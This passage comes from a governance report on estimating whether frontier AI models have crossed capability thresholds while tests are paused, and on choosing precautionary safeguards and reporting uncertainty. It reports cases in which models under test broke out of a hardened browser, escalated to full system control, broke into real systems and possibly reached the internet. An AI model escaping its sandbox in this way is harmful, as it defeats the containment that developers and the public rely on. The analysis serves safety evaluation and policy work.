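To set an upper bound, the assessor can calculate how fast growth would have to be to reach the threshold. Going from 8 hours to 64 in eight months takes three doublings, or one every 2.7 months. The sixfold rise METR measured over nine months was slower, at one doubling every 3.5 months. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in science questions, mathematics contests and software doubled every two to six months. The required pace is within that range, so the assessor cannot rule out a crossing.

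A forecaster can also estimate a probability from past windows. If *n* earlier eight-month windows and the present one are interchangeable, the chance that the present one had the largest gain is 1/(*n* + 1). If none of ten earlier windows had a gain of three doublings, the chance that this one did is at most 1 in 11, or 9%. With only five windows since 2023, it is at most 1 in 6, or 17%. This method doesn't require fitting a curve, but it assumes that progress isn't accelerating. The recent record shows acceleration, so the 9% is probably too low.

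A forecaster can also keep the median and standard deviation but drop the bell-shaped curve. Cantelli's inequality limits the chance that a quantity lies *k* or more standard deviations above its mean to at most 1/(1 + *k*²), whatever its distribution. In the worked case *k* is 1.07, so the bound is 47%. Few people would find this worst case plausible as an estimate, but it shows that the 14% depends partly on the shape of the curve.

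### When an interval is too wide to help

Even after so many underestimates, an assessor can make the intervals too wide. Doubling the standard deviation in the worked case gives a 95% interval from 2.5 to 410 hours, which would almost certainly contain the true value. But it also gives serious weight to horizons below a third of the last measurement, although nothing suggests that the developer's best model has got worse.

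Widening the interval can make a forecast less cautious, because it pushes every probability towards 50%. In the worked case, doubling the width raises the chance of a crossing from 14% to 30%. After 16 months, when the median is 128 hours, the same doubling would lower the chance from 76% to 64%, so an assessor who widened the interval to be safe would understate the risk. If the worry is faster growth, the right correction is a higher growth rate or an explicit chance of a jump.

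A coverage test cannot detect this fault, because an interval from one minute to a century would pass every time. A better score, where lower is better, adds the interval's width to a penalty for each miss. For 95% intervals, the standard penalty is 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval. If the worked case's assumptions are right, its interval would score about 4.4 doublings on average. An interval of five doublings either side would score about 10 doublings, even though it would hardly ever miss.

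Some intervals that accurately reflect the uncertainty are too wide to guide a decision. METR's January note gives an example from the AI Futures Project, whose timelines model includes a setting for how quickly each further doubling gets easier. Changing this setting can move the arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. No one could plan next year's safeguards from that range, but it shows that the rate at which doublings get easier is worth finding out.

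By the variance formula, jumps account for 45% of the variance in the worked case, measurement for 28% and the trend for 26%. Halving the old test's measurement error by re-examining it would lower the chance of a crossing only from 14% to 11%. Most of the uncertainty is about what happened after the test, so more work on the old transcripts can't remove it.

### How late a crossing might come to light

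While nobody is testing, the chance of detecting a crossing by testing is zero. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a theoretical model of the consequences. They rank dangers by severity and give the tests at each level a detection rate *r*. If testing is the only way to notice a crossing, the chance of missing it altogether is

P(miss) = exp(−total of *r* over all the levels above the threshold)

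If the rate is 0.5 for the first level above the threshold and 0.1 for each of the next four, the total is 0.9 and the chance of missing the crossing is 41%. If no tests cover the levels around the threshold, nobody can detect the crossing until models reach the next tested level. Bova and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the numbers don't indicate how common such misses are.

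In a later simulation based on real data, *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) used METR's original seven-month doubling time to project the success rates of future models at three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030. In METR's records, a task that takes a person twice as long costs roughly twice as much to run. Bova defined a full evaluation as one with tasks ranging from those a model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. He then cut the budget and assumed that evaluators would drop the hardest tasks first.

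Because a task's cost doubles each time its length doubles, the hardest tasks take up most of the money. Halving the budget therefore removes only about the last doubling of task length, and cutting it to one eighth removes about the last three. In each simulated round, an evaluator sampled some of the remaining tasks, and the AI system attempted them. Bova measured how long the evaluator took to notice that the system had passed a horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 291 hours. This lag was the median extra time before detection, counting only the runs in which detection happened.

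The effect of budget cuts depended on how the evaluator summarised the results. Using METR's fitted curve, the evaluator detected the crossing at about the right time even after large cuts. The other method, meant to resemble ordinary practice, was a score that gave harder tasks more weight. It worked well only with nearly the full budget. With less, the evaluator detected the crossing late and was increasingly likely to miss it throughout the period.

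The result is a good reason to record how hard each task is, but it probably overstates how well METR's method works. In the simulation, success followed the kind of curve that the method fits, with the same steepness for every model. Real models fit the curve less neatly. METR found that if Claude Opus 4.6 had not failed any tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have *fallen* from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve would have become steeper. An evaluator who has dropped the hardest tasks relies most on the curve in the range where it is least reliable.

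Neither study covers a complete stop. If the model in the worked case passed 64 hours in the sixth month, nobody could learn this from a test until the eighth, and METR's evaluations take at least another one to two weeks once they start. Until the results arrive, the assessor has only the projection to rely on.

### Why a horizon is not a probability of harm

The 14% is the chance that a model has passed a task-length threshold, not the chance of disaster. Getting from one to the other requires several further estimates.

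A model with a 50% horizon of 64 hours would fail about half of 64-hour tasks, so it can't be trusted with them. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply that β, the steepness of its success curve, is about 0.6. At that steepness, the model's 80% horizon would be only about 6 hours. Success rates would also rise gradually as the 50% horizon grows, with no jump at the 64-hour threshold. A model with a 50% horizon of 32 hours would complete 40% of 64-hour tasks, and even the last model tested, with a horizon of 8 hours, would complete 22%. An attacker who can tolerate failures might therefore get what they need from a model below the threshold.

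Performance on tests also differs from performance at work. In its January note, METR estimates that horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its agents completed its own staff's research tasks without help. Success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

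Fitting METR's curve to those four numbers, two for each date, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This crude calculation suggests that the 50% horizon on real work doubled about every five months, close to the pace on benchmarks but from a much lower level. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. This fits Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated charts greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on such work grew far more slowly from June to October than those charts predict.

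The assessor still has to ask whether long test tasks resemble the attack in question, even though research at OpenAI differs from hacking and a criminal may care less about reliability than an engineer does. AISI's simulated networks, for example, had no active defenders, and AISI does not claim to know how its results would carry over to defended systems. The assessor then has to consider whether anyone with bad intentions can get the model, whether the safeguards hold, and how much damage follows, none of which a capability test covers.

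Expert estimates can fill these steps in. Suppose a panel puts the yearly chance of a severe attack using this model at 2% if it has passed the threshold and 0.5% if it has not. The overall chance is then

0.14 × 2% + 0.86 × 0.5% = 0.7%

Allowing for the unmodelled jump would raise the chance of crossing to 23% and the estimate of harm to 0.8%. Doubling the panel's 2% to 4% would instead raise the estimate of harm to 1.0%. The panel's figures can therefore matter more to that estimate than refining the projection further. The 14% chance of crossing matters more for the developer's immediate obligations, because the developer's rules tie the stronger safeguards to the 64-hour threshold itself.

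## Choosing precautionary defaults while the data are missing

In the worked case, the assessor puts the chance that the model has passed 64 hours at 14%, and nobody can run a test. The developer's rules require stronger safeguards at 64 hours, but they do not cover cases where the developer doesn't know whether its model has reached that threshold. A precautionary default is the protective measure a developer applies in such cases, when the data cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

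### Which way missing evidence counts

A rule can require a developer to strengthen its safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. Under this rule, a developer without test results can keep the weaker safeguards. Alternatively, a rule can require the stronger safeguards until evidence shows that the model is below the threshold. This shifts the burden of proof from showing that the model is dangerous to showing that it is safe, so the stronger safeguards apply while evidence is missing.

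The difference in timing can be large. If both rules require 95% confidence, a developer that waits for proof of danger acts when the chance of a crossing reaches 95%, and one that needs proof of safety acts when it reaches 5%. In the worked case, the chance passes 5% a little over six months after the last test but takes about two years to reach 95%. By then the median horizon would be almost nine times the threshold.

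Anthropic's safety policy put the burden of proof on the developer in 2025. As Anthropic explained that May, it had to apply a higher standard of protection if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. The higher standard would therefore also have applied to a model just under the threshold. The core commitment in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers models that "reach" a threshold, but OpenAI has repeatedly applied it to models that only might have reached one.

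### What developers knew when they chose caution

Anthropic first used its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the previous model was far enough below the threshold but had improved on some stand-in tasks for bioweapons work, so the company started preparing the protections for its successor. Opus 4 then did clearly better on such tasks, and some outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that the company was not certain the model posed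 severe bioweapon risks but had not ruled them out.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the tests still ruled out a need for the next level up, ASL-4, and let Anthropic release the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the ordinary protections. For Opus 4, the company added filters that block a narrow range of weapons-related information, along with more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. The new safeguards blocked every harmful response when Anthropic reran its biology prompts. The company left open a return to the ordinary protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

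OpenAI had weaker evidence in July 2025 when it rated ChatGPT agent High for biological and chemical risk. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than o3 on a set of hard virology questions. Seven outside experts found that it could do days of research in minutes, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

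OpenAI mainly argued that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several small gains can add up to crossing it even if none looks important alone. This reasoning avoids the weakness in the EU Code's provision for similar models, under which a developer might compare each model only with the one before. OpenAI then applied the High rating routinely, giving it to GPT-5's reasoning model the following month and still using it for the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6.

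OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below its High threshold for cybersecurity, but predicted in the model's system card that models would cross it soon. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reports that the model was the first to pass all three of the company's cyber tests: professional hacking challenges, a benchmark of weaknesses in web applications, and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, partly because the simulated network has no defenders. Passing them therefore meant only that OpenAI could no longer rule out High.

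Models with similar scores could be classified differently. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, yet it scored 87% on the benchmark used to measure consistency, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also soon made a firmer claim than the system card did. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

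Later tests justified the precautions OpenAI took with Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. It began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Over the next 25 days, OpenAI collected much stronger evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reports that the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several unknown flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. OpenAI then designated it Critical.

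OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating, because it had put the new security requirements in place. Work could therefore resume without a lower estimate of the danger.

### Inconclusive tests and absent tests

All four decisions followed tests that gave unclear results. When data are missing, there may be no tests at all, and only part of the approach applies.

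The burden of proof and the practice of preparing safeguards before a model needs them still apply when test data are missing. But the phrase "cannot rule out" was useful to Anthropic and OpenAI because their tests could rule out the danger for other models, such as Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Without tests, an assessor cannot strictly rule it out for any model. A developer that followed the phrase literally would have to restrict a slightly altered version of a harmless model as tightly as Astra.

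When a model refuses to answer a question in a test of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counts the refusal as a success in deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals do not make it look less capable. An assessor can treat missing results in any incomplete test similarly. Because of technical problems, OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in the web benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on those. Its score on all 40 would have been about 77% if it had failed the missing six and 92% if it had passed them, so a cautious assessor would use 92%.

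When the whole test is missing, this method gives a range from 0 to 100%, which is no help. The assessor needs a projected probability and a rule for deciding what probability is too high.

### How likely a crossing has to be

The rule weighs the cost of a safeguard against the loss it might prevent. Let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *L* the loss the safeguard would avoid if it has, and *C* the cost of the safeguard over the same period. On average, the safeguard avoids a loss of *p* × *L*, so it is worth having when

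*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*

If the developer in the worked case judges that the safeguards would avoid a loss 20 times their cost, the trigger is 1/20, or 5%. At 14%, the safeguards avoid an expected loss of 2.8 times their cost, so the developer should apply them even though the model has probably not crossed the threshold.

The figure of 20 is a judgement that people will disagree about. But at a 14% probability, the safeguards are justified whenever the avoided loss is more than about seven times their cost, so an assessor who could only place the ratio between 10 and 100 would reach the same decision.

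Disagreement about the trend matters more. Under METR's three growth rates, the chances of a crossing were 3%, 11% and 39%, and the lowest is below the trigger. An assessor who finds all three rates equally plausible should use the average, 18%, because expected loss rises in proportion to the probability of a crossing. Compared with the middle estimate of 11%, the 39% estimate raises expected loss far more than the 3% estimate lowers it.

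The simple rule also assumes that the safeguards prevent nothing if the model is still below the threshold. If they would avoid a loss *B* even then, the trigger becomes

*p* > (*C* − *B*) / (*L* − *B*)

If *B* is half the cost, the trigger falls from 5% to 2.6%. If *B* is larger than the cost, the safeguards are worth having for every model and the developer doesn't need a trigger. This could happen in the worked case, where the expert panel put the yearly chance of a severe attack at 2% above the 64-hour threshold and 0.5% below it. Safeguards that stopped the same share of attacks on both sides would avoid losses worth five times their cost even below the threshold. The 5% trigger therefore makes sense only if the stronger safeguards mainly stop long, complex attacks that a weaker model could not carry out, and the developer should check that they do.

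The rule works badly for catastrophes. If someone values the avoided loss at a million times the cost of the precaution, the rule calls for the precaution whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds one in a million, and no evaluation or projection can establish that a chance is that low. The result depends almost entirely on how the assessor values the catastrophe. This is a good reason to apply a cheap safeguard permanently, but the same arithmetic applied to a complete halt would forbid almost any further work, which few developers or governments would accept.

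### Giving old evidence an expiry date

A developer can also use the rule to work out how long to rely on its last test. In the worked case, the chance of a crossing is 3.4% after six months without data and 7.8% after seven. It passes 5% after about 6.4 months, when the old result stops justifying the ordinary safeguards. That date depends on how much the safeguards are worth.

| Avoided loss as a multiple of cost | Trigger | Old evidence expires after |
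|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 4.9 months |
| 20 | 5% | 6.4 months |
| 10 | 10% | 7.4 months |
| 5 | 20% | 8.7 months |

If two estimates of the safeguards' value differ by a factor of twenty, the dates they give differ by less than four months, because the chance of a crossing rises quickly in this period. METR's fastest and slowest growth rates give dates of roughly five and nine months, a similar spread. Allowing for a sudden jump in ability, with a probability that rises evenly to 15% over the eight months, brings the date forward to about five months.

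A result's age is measured from the last valid test of the model, which may have been well before testing stopped. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and Anthropic's pause in outside cyber tests lasted at most 39 days. Both were shorter than the 6.4-month limit, but a 39-day pause would put a result over that limit if it was already six months old when the pause began.

A developer should set the date as soon as it completes the test, before anyone knows whether there will be a gap. The date is easier to agree on then, because no product is waiting for release yet. The developer must also allow time to put the safeguards in place. If that takes two months, work has to start at 4.4 months, when the chance of a crossing is still only about 0.5%. Anthropic did something like this in 2025 by preparing its ASL-3 protections when its current model did not need them.

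### What it would be worth to restore a test

The same figures show how much a developer should be willing to spend to get a test running again. After eight months, the best choice without a test is to pay for the safeguards. With a perfect test, the developer would pay for them only if the model had crossed the threshold. The chance of that is 14%, so the test would save 86% of the cost of the safeguards on average.

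Before the expiry date, the saving comes from avoiding a loss. The developer would otherwise be running without the safeguards, and a perfect test would catch the crossings it was missing. In general, the value of a perfect test is

*p* × (*L* − *C*) before the expiry date

(1 − *p*) × *C* after it

After four months, this is about 5% of the cost of the safeguards. It rises to 95% at the expiry date and falls to 50% after a year, when a crossing is as likely as not. A developer that can afford only one round of tests during a long gap should therefore run it close to the expiry date, when the case for and against the safeguards is closest to even.

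A real test might detect 80% of crossings and wrongly report a crossing for 10% of models below the threshold. A clean result after eight months would then lower the chance of a crossing from 14% to 3.5%, which is below the trigger, so the developer could return to the ordinary safeguards. This test is worth about 24% of the cost of the extra safeguards, after allowing for the crossings it would miss.

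A test that detects only 60% of crossings can't change this decision, because a clean result would still leave a 6.7% chance of a crossing and the developer would have to apply the safeguards either way. With the same rate of false alarms, the test would have to detect at least 71% of crossings to affect the decision. Before running a quick, partial test during a gap, an assessor should work out whether any possible result could change the decision, even if the test might reassure people.

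Any decision to restore a test should take into account the danger of running it. OpenAI and Anthropic suspended their tests in July 2026 because models had broken into real systems during them. A test in a better-sealed environment may cost more and take longer to prepare, but it still makes sense to compare its cost with that of the safeguards.

### Measures short of a halt

Developers can add protection in steps, and they need to compare the extra cost of each step with the extra loss it avoids. Suppose the developer in the worked case splits its safeguards into two parts and also considers stopping all work on the model. All costs and losses in the table are multiples of the cost of the full safeguards.

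| Step | Extra cost | Extra loss avoided if the model has crossed | Trigger | Reached after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor all tool use and give access only to vetted users | 0.25 | 12 | 2.1% | 5.5 months |
| Add the rest of the safeguards | 0.75 | 8 | 9.4% | 7.3 months |
| Halt all work on the model | 6 | 10 | 60% | 13 months |

After six months, monitoring and restricted access are already justified, but the full set of safeguards is not. After eight months, the 14% chance justifies the full set but is far too low to justify a halt. These numbers are invented, but the pattern should be common because the least burdensome steps often remove much of the risk.

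OpenAI's response to Astra followed similar steps. From 7 August, it required monitoring for all of the model's tool use. It let some training and testing continue in stricter environments and kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller-scale work. At release, OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and to have the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered high-risk. Anthropic's ASL-3 filters were similarly narrow. Anthropic expected them to add only moderate computing costs, and it let vetted organisations apply for exemptions.

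Unlike the other steps, a pause in training stops most of the growth in the projection, because the model stops changing. The chance of a crossing then stays close to where it was, though better agent software could still raise it. A pause in all tool use, like OpenAI's in September, also stops most tests of what the model can do, so the developer may have to exempt safety tests to avoid prolonging the gap in evaluation data.

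### How other rules treat missing evidence

International trade law has a default for missing data. Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which covers food safety and the health of animals and plants, allows a country to restrict imports provisionally when it lacks enough scientific evidence to assess the risk. The country must base the restriction on the relevant information it has, seek the missing evidence, and review the restriction within a reasonable period.

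The WTO's Appellate Body clarified the condition in 2003, in a dispute over Japan's restrictions on American apples. A country can rely on Article 5.7 when there is too little evidence for an adequate risk assessment, but not merely because scientists remain uncertain after extensive research. The article therefore suits missing data better than the four AI cases, where the developers had many conflicting results. Its most useful feature for AI is the duty to keep seeking evidence. OpenAI has treated its models as High for biological risk for more than a year, and a developer that does this without trying to find out whether the rating is right is using precaution as a substitute for evidence.

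The European Commission's communication on the precautionary principle (2000) says a precautionary measure should be proportionate to the level of protection sought, treat similar cases alike, and be consistent with earlier measures. Officials should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as new science arrives. The communication notes that where products need approval before sale, as medicines do, the law treats them as dangerous until the company shows otherwise. For other products, the Commission preferred to decide case by case whether to require the producer to supply the evidence.

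US nuclear regulation gives operators some leeway when they miss a safety test. Plants must regularly test safety equipment such as backup pumps, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard technical specifications generally let an operator stretch the interval between tests by 25%. An operator that discovers it has missed a test does not have to treat the equipment as failed straight away. It has up to 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer, to run the test, but if it takes more than 24 hours, it must evaluate and manage the risk. If it does not complete the test in the time allowed, or the equipment fails, it must follow the specifications' rules for unavailable equipment, which can mean shutting down the reactor.

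This leniency is reasonable because decades of plant records show that equipment nearly always still works when the operator tests it. A frontier model in training, however, is expected to change. If the developer in the worked case tested every six months and used the nuclear industry's 25% extension, the chance of a crossing would rise from 3.4% on the due date to 10.8% at the end of the extension. A grace period is safe only if the developer bases its length on how fast the risk grows.

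The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows developers to proceed only if they determine that the risk is acceptable, and requires them to act before proceeding if they can reasonably foresee that it soon will not be. Its preamble endorses the precautionary principle where data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment, and therefore states that developers should consider the trajectory of research when identifying risks. Developers must also apply a safety margin that accounts for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out its full abilities, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that people might get around.

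The Code does not set the size of the margin, but the decision rule can. In the worked case, the median horizon is about 24 hours when the chance of a crossing reaches 5%. The 5% trigger therefore means acting when the threshold is still 2.6 times the best estimate. The expiry date also fits the Code, because developers must tell the EU's AI Office under what foreseeable conditions their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

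The Code's appendix on independent evaluation lets a developer go ahead without an outside evaluator if it starts looking early and still cannot find a qualified one. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception would be hard to extend to a developer that turned a qualified evaluator away.

### Precaution carries risks too

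The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle, taken strictly, gives no guidance. Every option carries risk, so a principle that forbids risky choices forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. People who find the principle helpful are usually considering only some of the risks.

AI safeguards illustrate his point. Defenders use capable models to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them, so restricting a model can leave systems exposed. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work. According to Axios, the interruptions can also affect tasks unrelated to security, and a flagged task stops for customers who connect their own software to the model.

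The decision rule can meet this objection by counting these harms as part of the cost of the safeguards, which could change the decision. If the harm to defenders tripled that cost in the worked case, the avoided loss would be only 6.7 times the cost and the trigger would rise to 15%, just above the estimated 14%. The developer should then look for a measure with a lower total cost, such as giving security teams access after verifying their identity. Sunstein's argument is strong against a default that ignores the cost of caution, but much weaker against this rule once it counts these harms.

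### Competitors and Anthropic's pause pledge

A developer that restrains itself may also lose ground to a less careful rival. Anthropic once committed to pausing training if its models' abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic argued in its revised policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

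The argument has some force, because a safeguard avoids less harm if attackers can use someone else's model. If there is a 50% chance that attackers would do the same damage with a rival's unprotected model, the avoided loss in the worked case falls from 20 times the cost to 10 times, and the trigger rises to 10%. The 14% chance would still justify the safeguards, but it would not if the chance of the same damage were 75%, because the trigger would then be 20%.

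But the developer making this estimate benefits from a high answer. If every developer reasons this way about its rivals, all of them will weaken their safeguards and so make their estimates correct. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards decline across the industry. An outside assessor should therefore ask for evidence that a comparable unprotected model is available.

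The argument also concerns halts, the most burdensome measure, and gives little reason to skip monitoring or to give everyone unrestricted access. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described OpenAI and Anthropic as diverging, with OpenAI pausing some work while Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused its higher-risk training environments, so losing the pledge had not stopped it from pausing when it saw a specific danger. A pause can even help a company compete. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued to Axios that OpenAI would have lost more of its researchers without one.

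Without the pledge, outsiders have fewer commitments to hold Anthropic to. They can no longer predict from its policy that it will pause, so an assessor who had counted on a pause if other safeguards failed has to lower the estimate of how much harm Anthropic's safeguards would prevent.

### Whether a default encourages developers to stop testing

A lenient default gives developers a reason not to test. Suppose the developer in the worked case may keep its ordinary safeguards until someone shows that the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer runs a perfect test, it pays for the test and has a 14% chance of also having to pay for stronger safeguards, whereas it pays nothing if it doesn't test. A developer that cares only about its own costs will therefore never restart its tests, and it expects to save more by waiting if it thinks a bad result is more likely.

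A strict default reverses this. Once the old evidence expires, a developer that does not test must pay for the safeguards, while one that tests has an 86% chance of avoiding them. Testing then saves money on average if it costs less than 86% of the price of the safeguards.

The developer has less incentive to test as it becomes more likely that the model has crossed the threshold. At a 90% chance, a perfect test would save, on average, only a tenth of the cost of the safeguards, so the developer may prefer to accept the default without testing. The default still protects the public, but nobody learns how far past the threshold the model has gone or whether it is approaching the next one. A regulator who wants that information would have to require the test, just as Article 5.7 requires countries to seek the evidence they lack.

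An overly strict default can also discourage a developer from stopping a dangerous test. Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations on the day it found evidence that Claude might have reached the internet. If suspending them had automatically forced the company to withdraw its models, it would have had a strong reason to keep the tests running while it investigated. An expiry date avoids this problem because a developer with recent results can stop at once and still have months to make its tests safe.

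## Stating the judgement to the people who rely on it

An assessor who has put the chance of a crossing at 14% still has to explain it to people who did none of the work. A regulator may be deciding whether to allow a release, and a company's board whether to pay for new tests. AI evaluators have no common standard for what their reports include or leave out, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A statement made during a data gap should contain:

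1. the claim, worded precisely enough that a later test could prove it wrong ("the model's 50% time horizon on cyber tasks has passed 64 hours", rather than "the model is dangerous");
2. the probability, with a range;
3. the strength of knowledge, meaning how good the evidence behind the probability is;
4. the date of the newest evidence and the version of the model it covers;
5. what is missing and why, including whether the reason is itself evidence about the risk;
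6. the assumptions that would change the probability most if they were wrong;
7. the precautionary default in force;
8. the date by which the assessor will review the statement, and the events that would bring the review forward.

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have had rules for most of these for years.

### Separating likelihood from confidence

US intelligence analysts often have to report on things they cannot observe. Their rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in 2015. The directive distinguishes how likely an event is from how confident the analyst is in the basis for that judgement. The two can vary independently. An analyst has excellent evidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but might also answer 50% to a question they know nothing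 about.

Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. "It is unlikely, with low confidence, that the model has crossed the threshold" could mean that the model probably hasn't crossed it but the evidence is poor, or that the analyst thinks there is a fair chance it has.

Several of the directive's other rules are useful when fresh data are unavailable. Analysts should say how old their information is and whether it is still current. If they use an assumption to fill an important gap, they should state it and explain the implications if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name the signs that would change their judgement.

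The directive's main weakness is that it lists what confidence can depend on but doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence. A paper from the National Intelligence University reports that analysts and agencies have therefore used the term inconsistently.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. In its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) told authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Authors can then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should give only the two ratings.

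In the worked case, the evidence is one old test and a projection, and plausible growth rates give answers from 3% to 39%. This is limited evidence with low agreement. Under the guidance, authors should generally have high or very high confidence before they assign a likelihood to an event, so a strict reading would keep the 14% out of the statement.

That caution makes sense for a scientific body whose readers may take any published number as settled. It works less well when a developer has to decide whether to apply safeguards, because that decision depends on a probability even if nobody publishes one. An assessor should therefore give the number, as ICD 203 allows, and describe the evidence in the IPCC's two parts. The IPCC's rule against using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance is also worth adopting.

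The two systems use the same words for different probabilities:

| Probability in the worked case | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (slowest growth) | Almost no chance | Very unlikely |
| 14% (main estimate) | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 39% (fastest growth) | Unlikely | About as likely as not |

A reader who knows one scale would misread a statement written in the other, which is a good reason to print the number.

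### Describing the range and the strength of knowledge

AI researchers often report results without stating the uncertainty. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, examined 28 sets of published results on the fairness of hiring software. Twenty-one of them contained single figures with no measure of how much those figures might vary.

Wilson and colleagues then reanalysed data on a language model that ranked the CVs of equally qualified Black and white men. They first counted a ranking as discriminatory if the model selected one group at less than 80% of the other's rate. This happened in 55% of cases (95% confidence interval 54.1% to 56.7%). With a cut-off of 67%, based on statistical significance, the figure fell to 21%. They suggested reporting the chance of harm as a range from about 20% to 57%, because experts disagree on the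 right cut-off.

The confidence interval was less than three points wide, but the choice of definition moved the result by almost 35 points. In the worked case, reporting only the statistical error around one trend line would be as misleading as reporting only that interval, so the assessor should report the full range of 3% to 39%.

To rate the strength of knowledge, Wilson and colleagues use criteria published by Flage and Aven in 2009. Knowledge is strong if all four of these conditions hold:

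- experts understand the phenomenon, and their models are known to predict it accurately enough;
- there is plenty of reliable data;
- the assumptions are very reasonable;
- experts broadly agree.

Knowledge is weak if even one of the conditions fails badly, for example if there are no data or the models are known to predict poorly. Knowledge is weak in the worked case because there are no recent data and similar projections have recently come out too low. But a strict assessor would call almost every judgement in a data gap weak, whether the last test was three weeks or three years ago, so naming the conditions that fail is more informative than giving the rating alone. A weak rating does not mean the assessor did poor work, since a careful assessment can have very little data behind it.

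Wilson and colleagues propose putting all this on a one-page "AI Risk Report Card", which covers the activity, the consequence, its severity, two kinds of uncertainty and an overall risk level. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether it helps readers. The overall level is the least convincing part. Their example card rates the hiring model "very high risk" because of moderate harm and high uncertainty, but the criteria they reproduce list moderate consequences with weak knowledge as an example of *moderate* risk. The worst rankings in the data might justify the higher rating, but a reader could not tell from the card. The card also has no place for the age of the evidence or a review date, both of which matter when fresh data are unavailable.

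### How readers interpret words and numbers

Readers disagree widely about what words such as "unlikely" mean. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences from an IPCC report, four of them altered to include low-probability terms. The volunteers estimated the probability that the IPCC's authors had in mind. One group saw only the words, a second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each term.

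The IPCC used "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%, but the median estimate was 33% in the two groups of readers who saw no numbers in the text, the same as for "unlikely". When the text included numbers, the medians were 17% for "very unlikely" and 24% for "unlikely". Across four terms, the share of estimates outside the IPCC's intended range was 53% without numbers and 41% with them.

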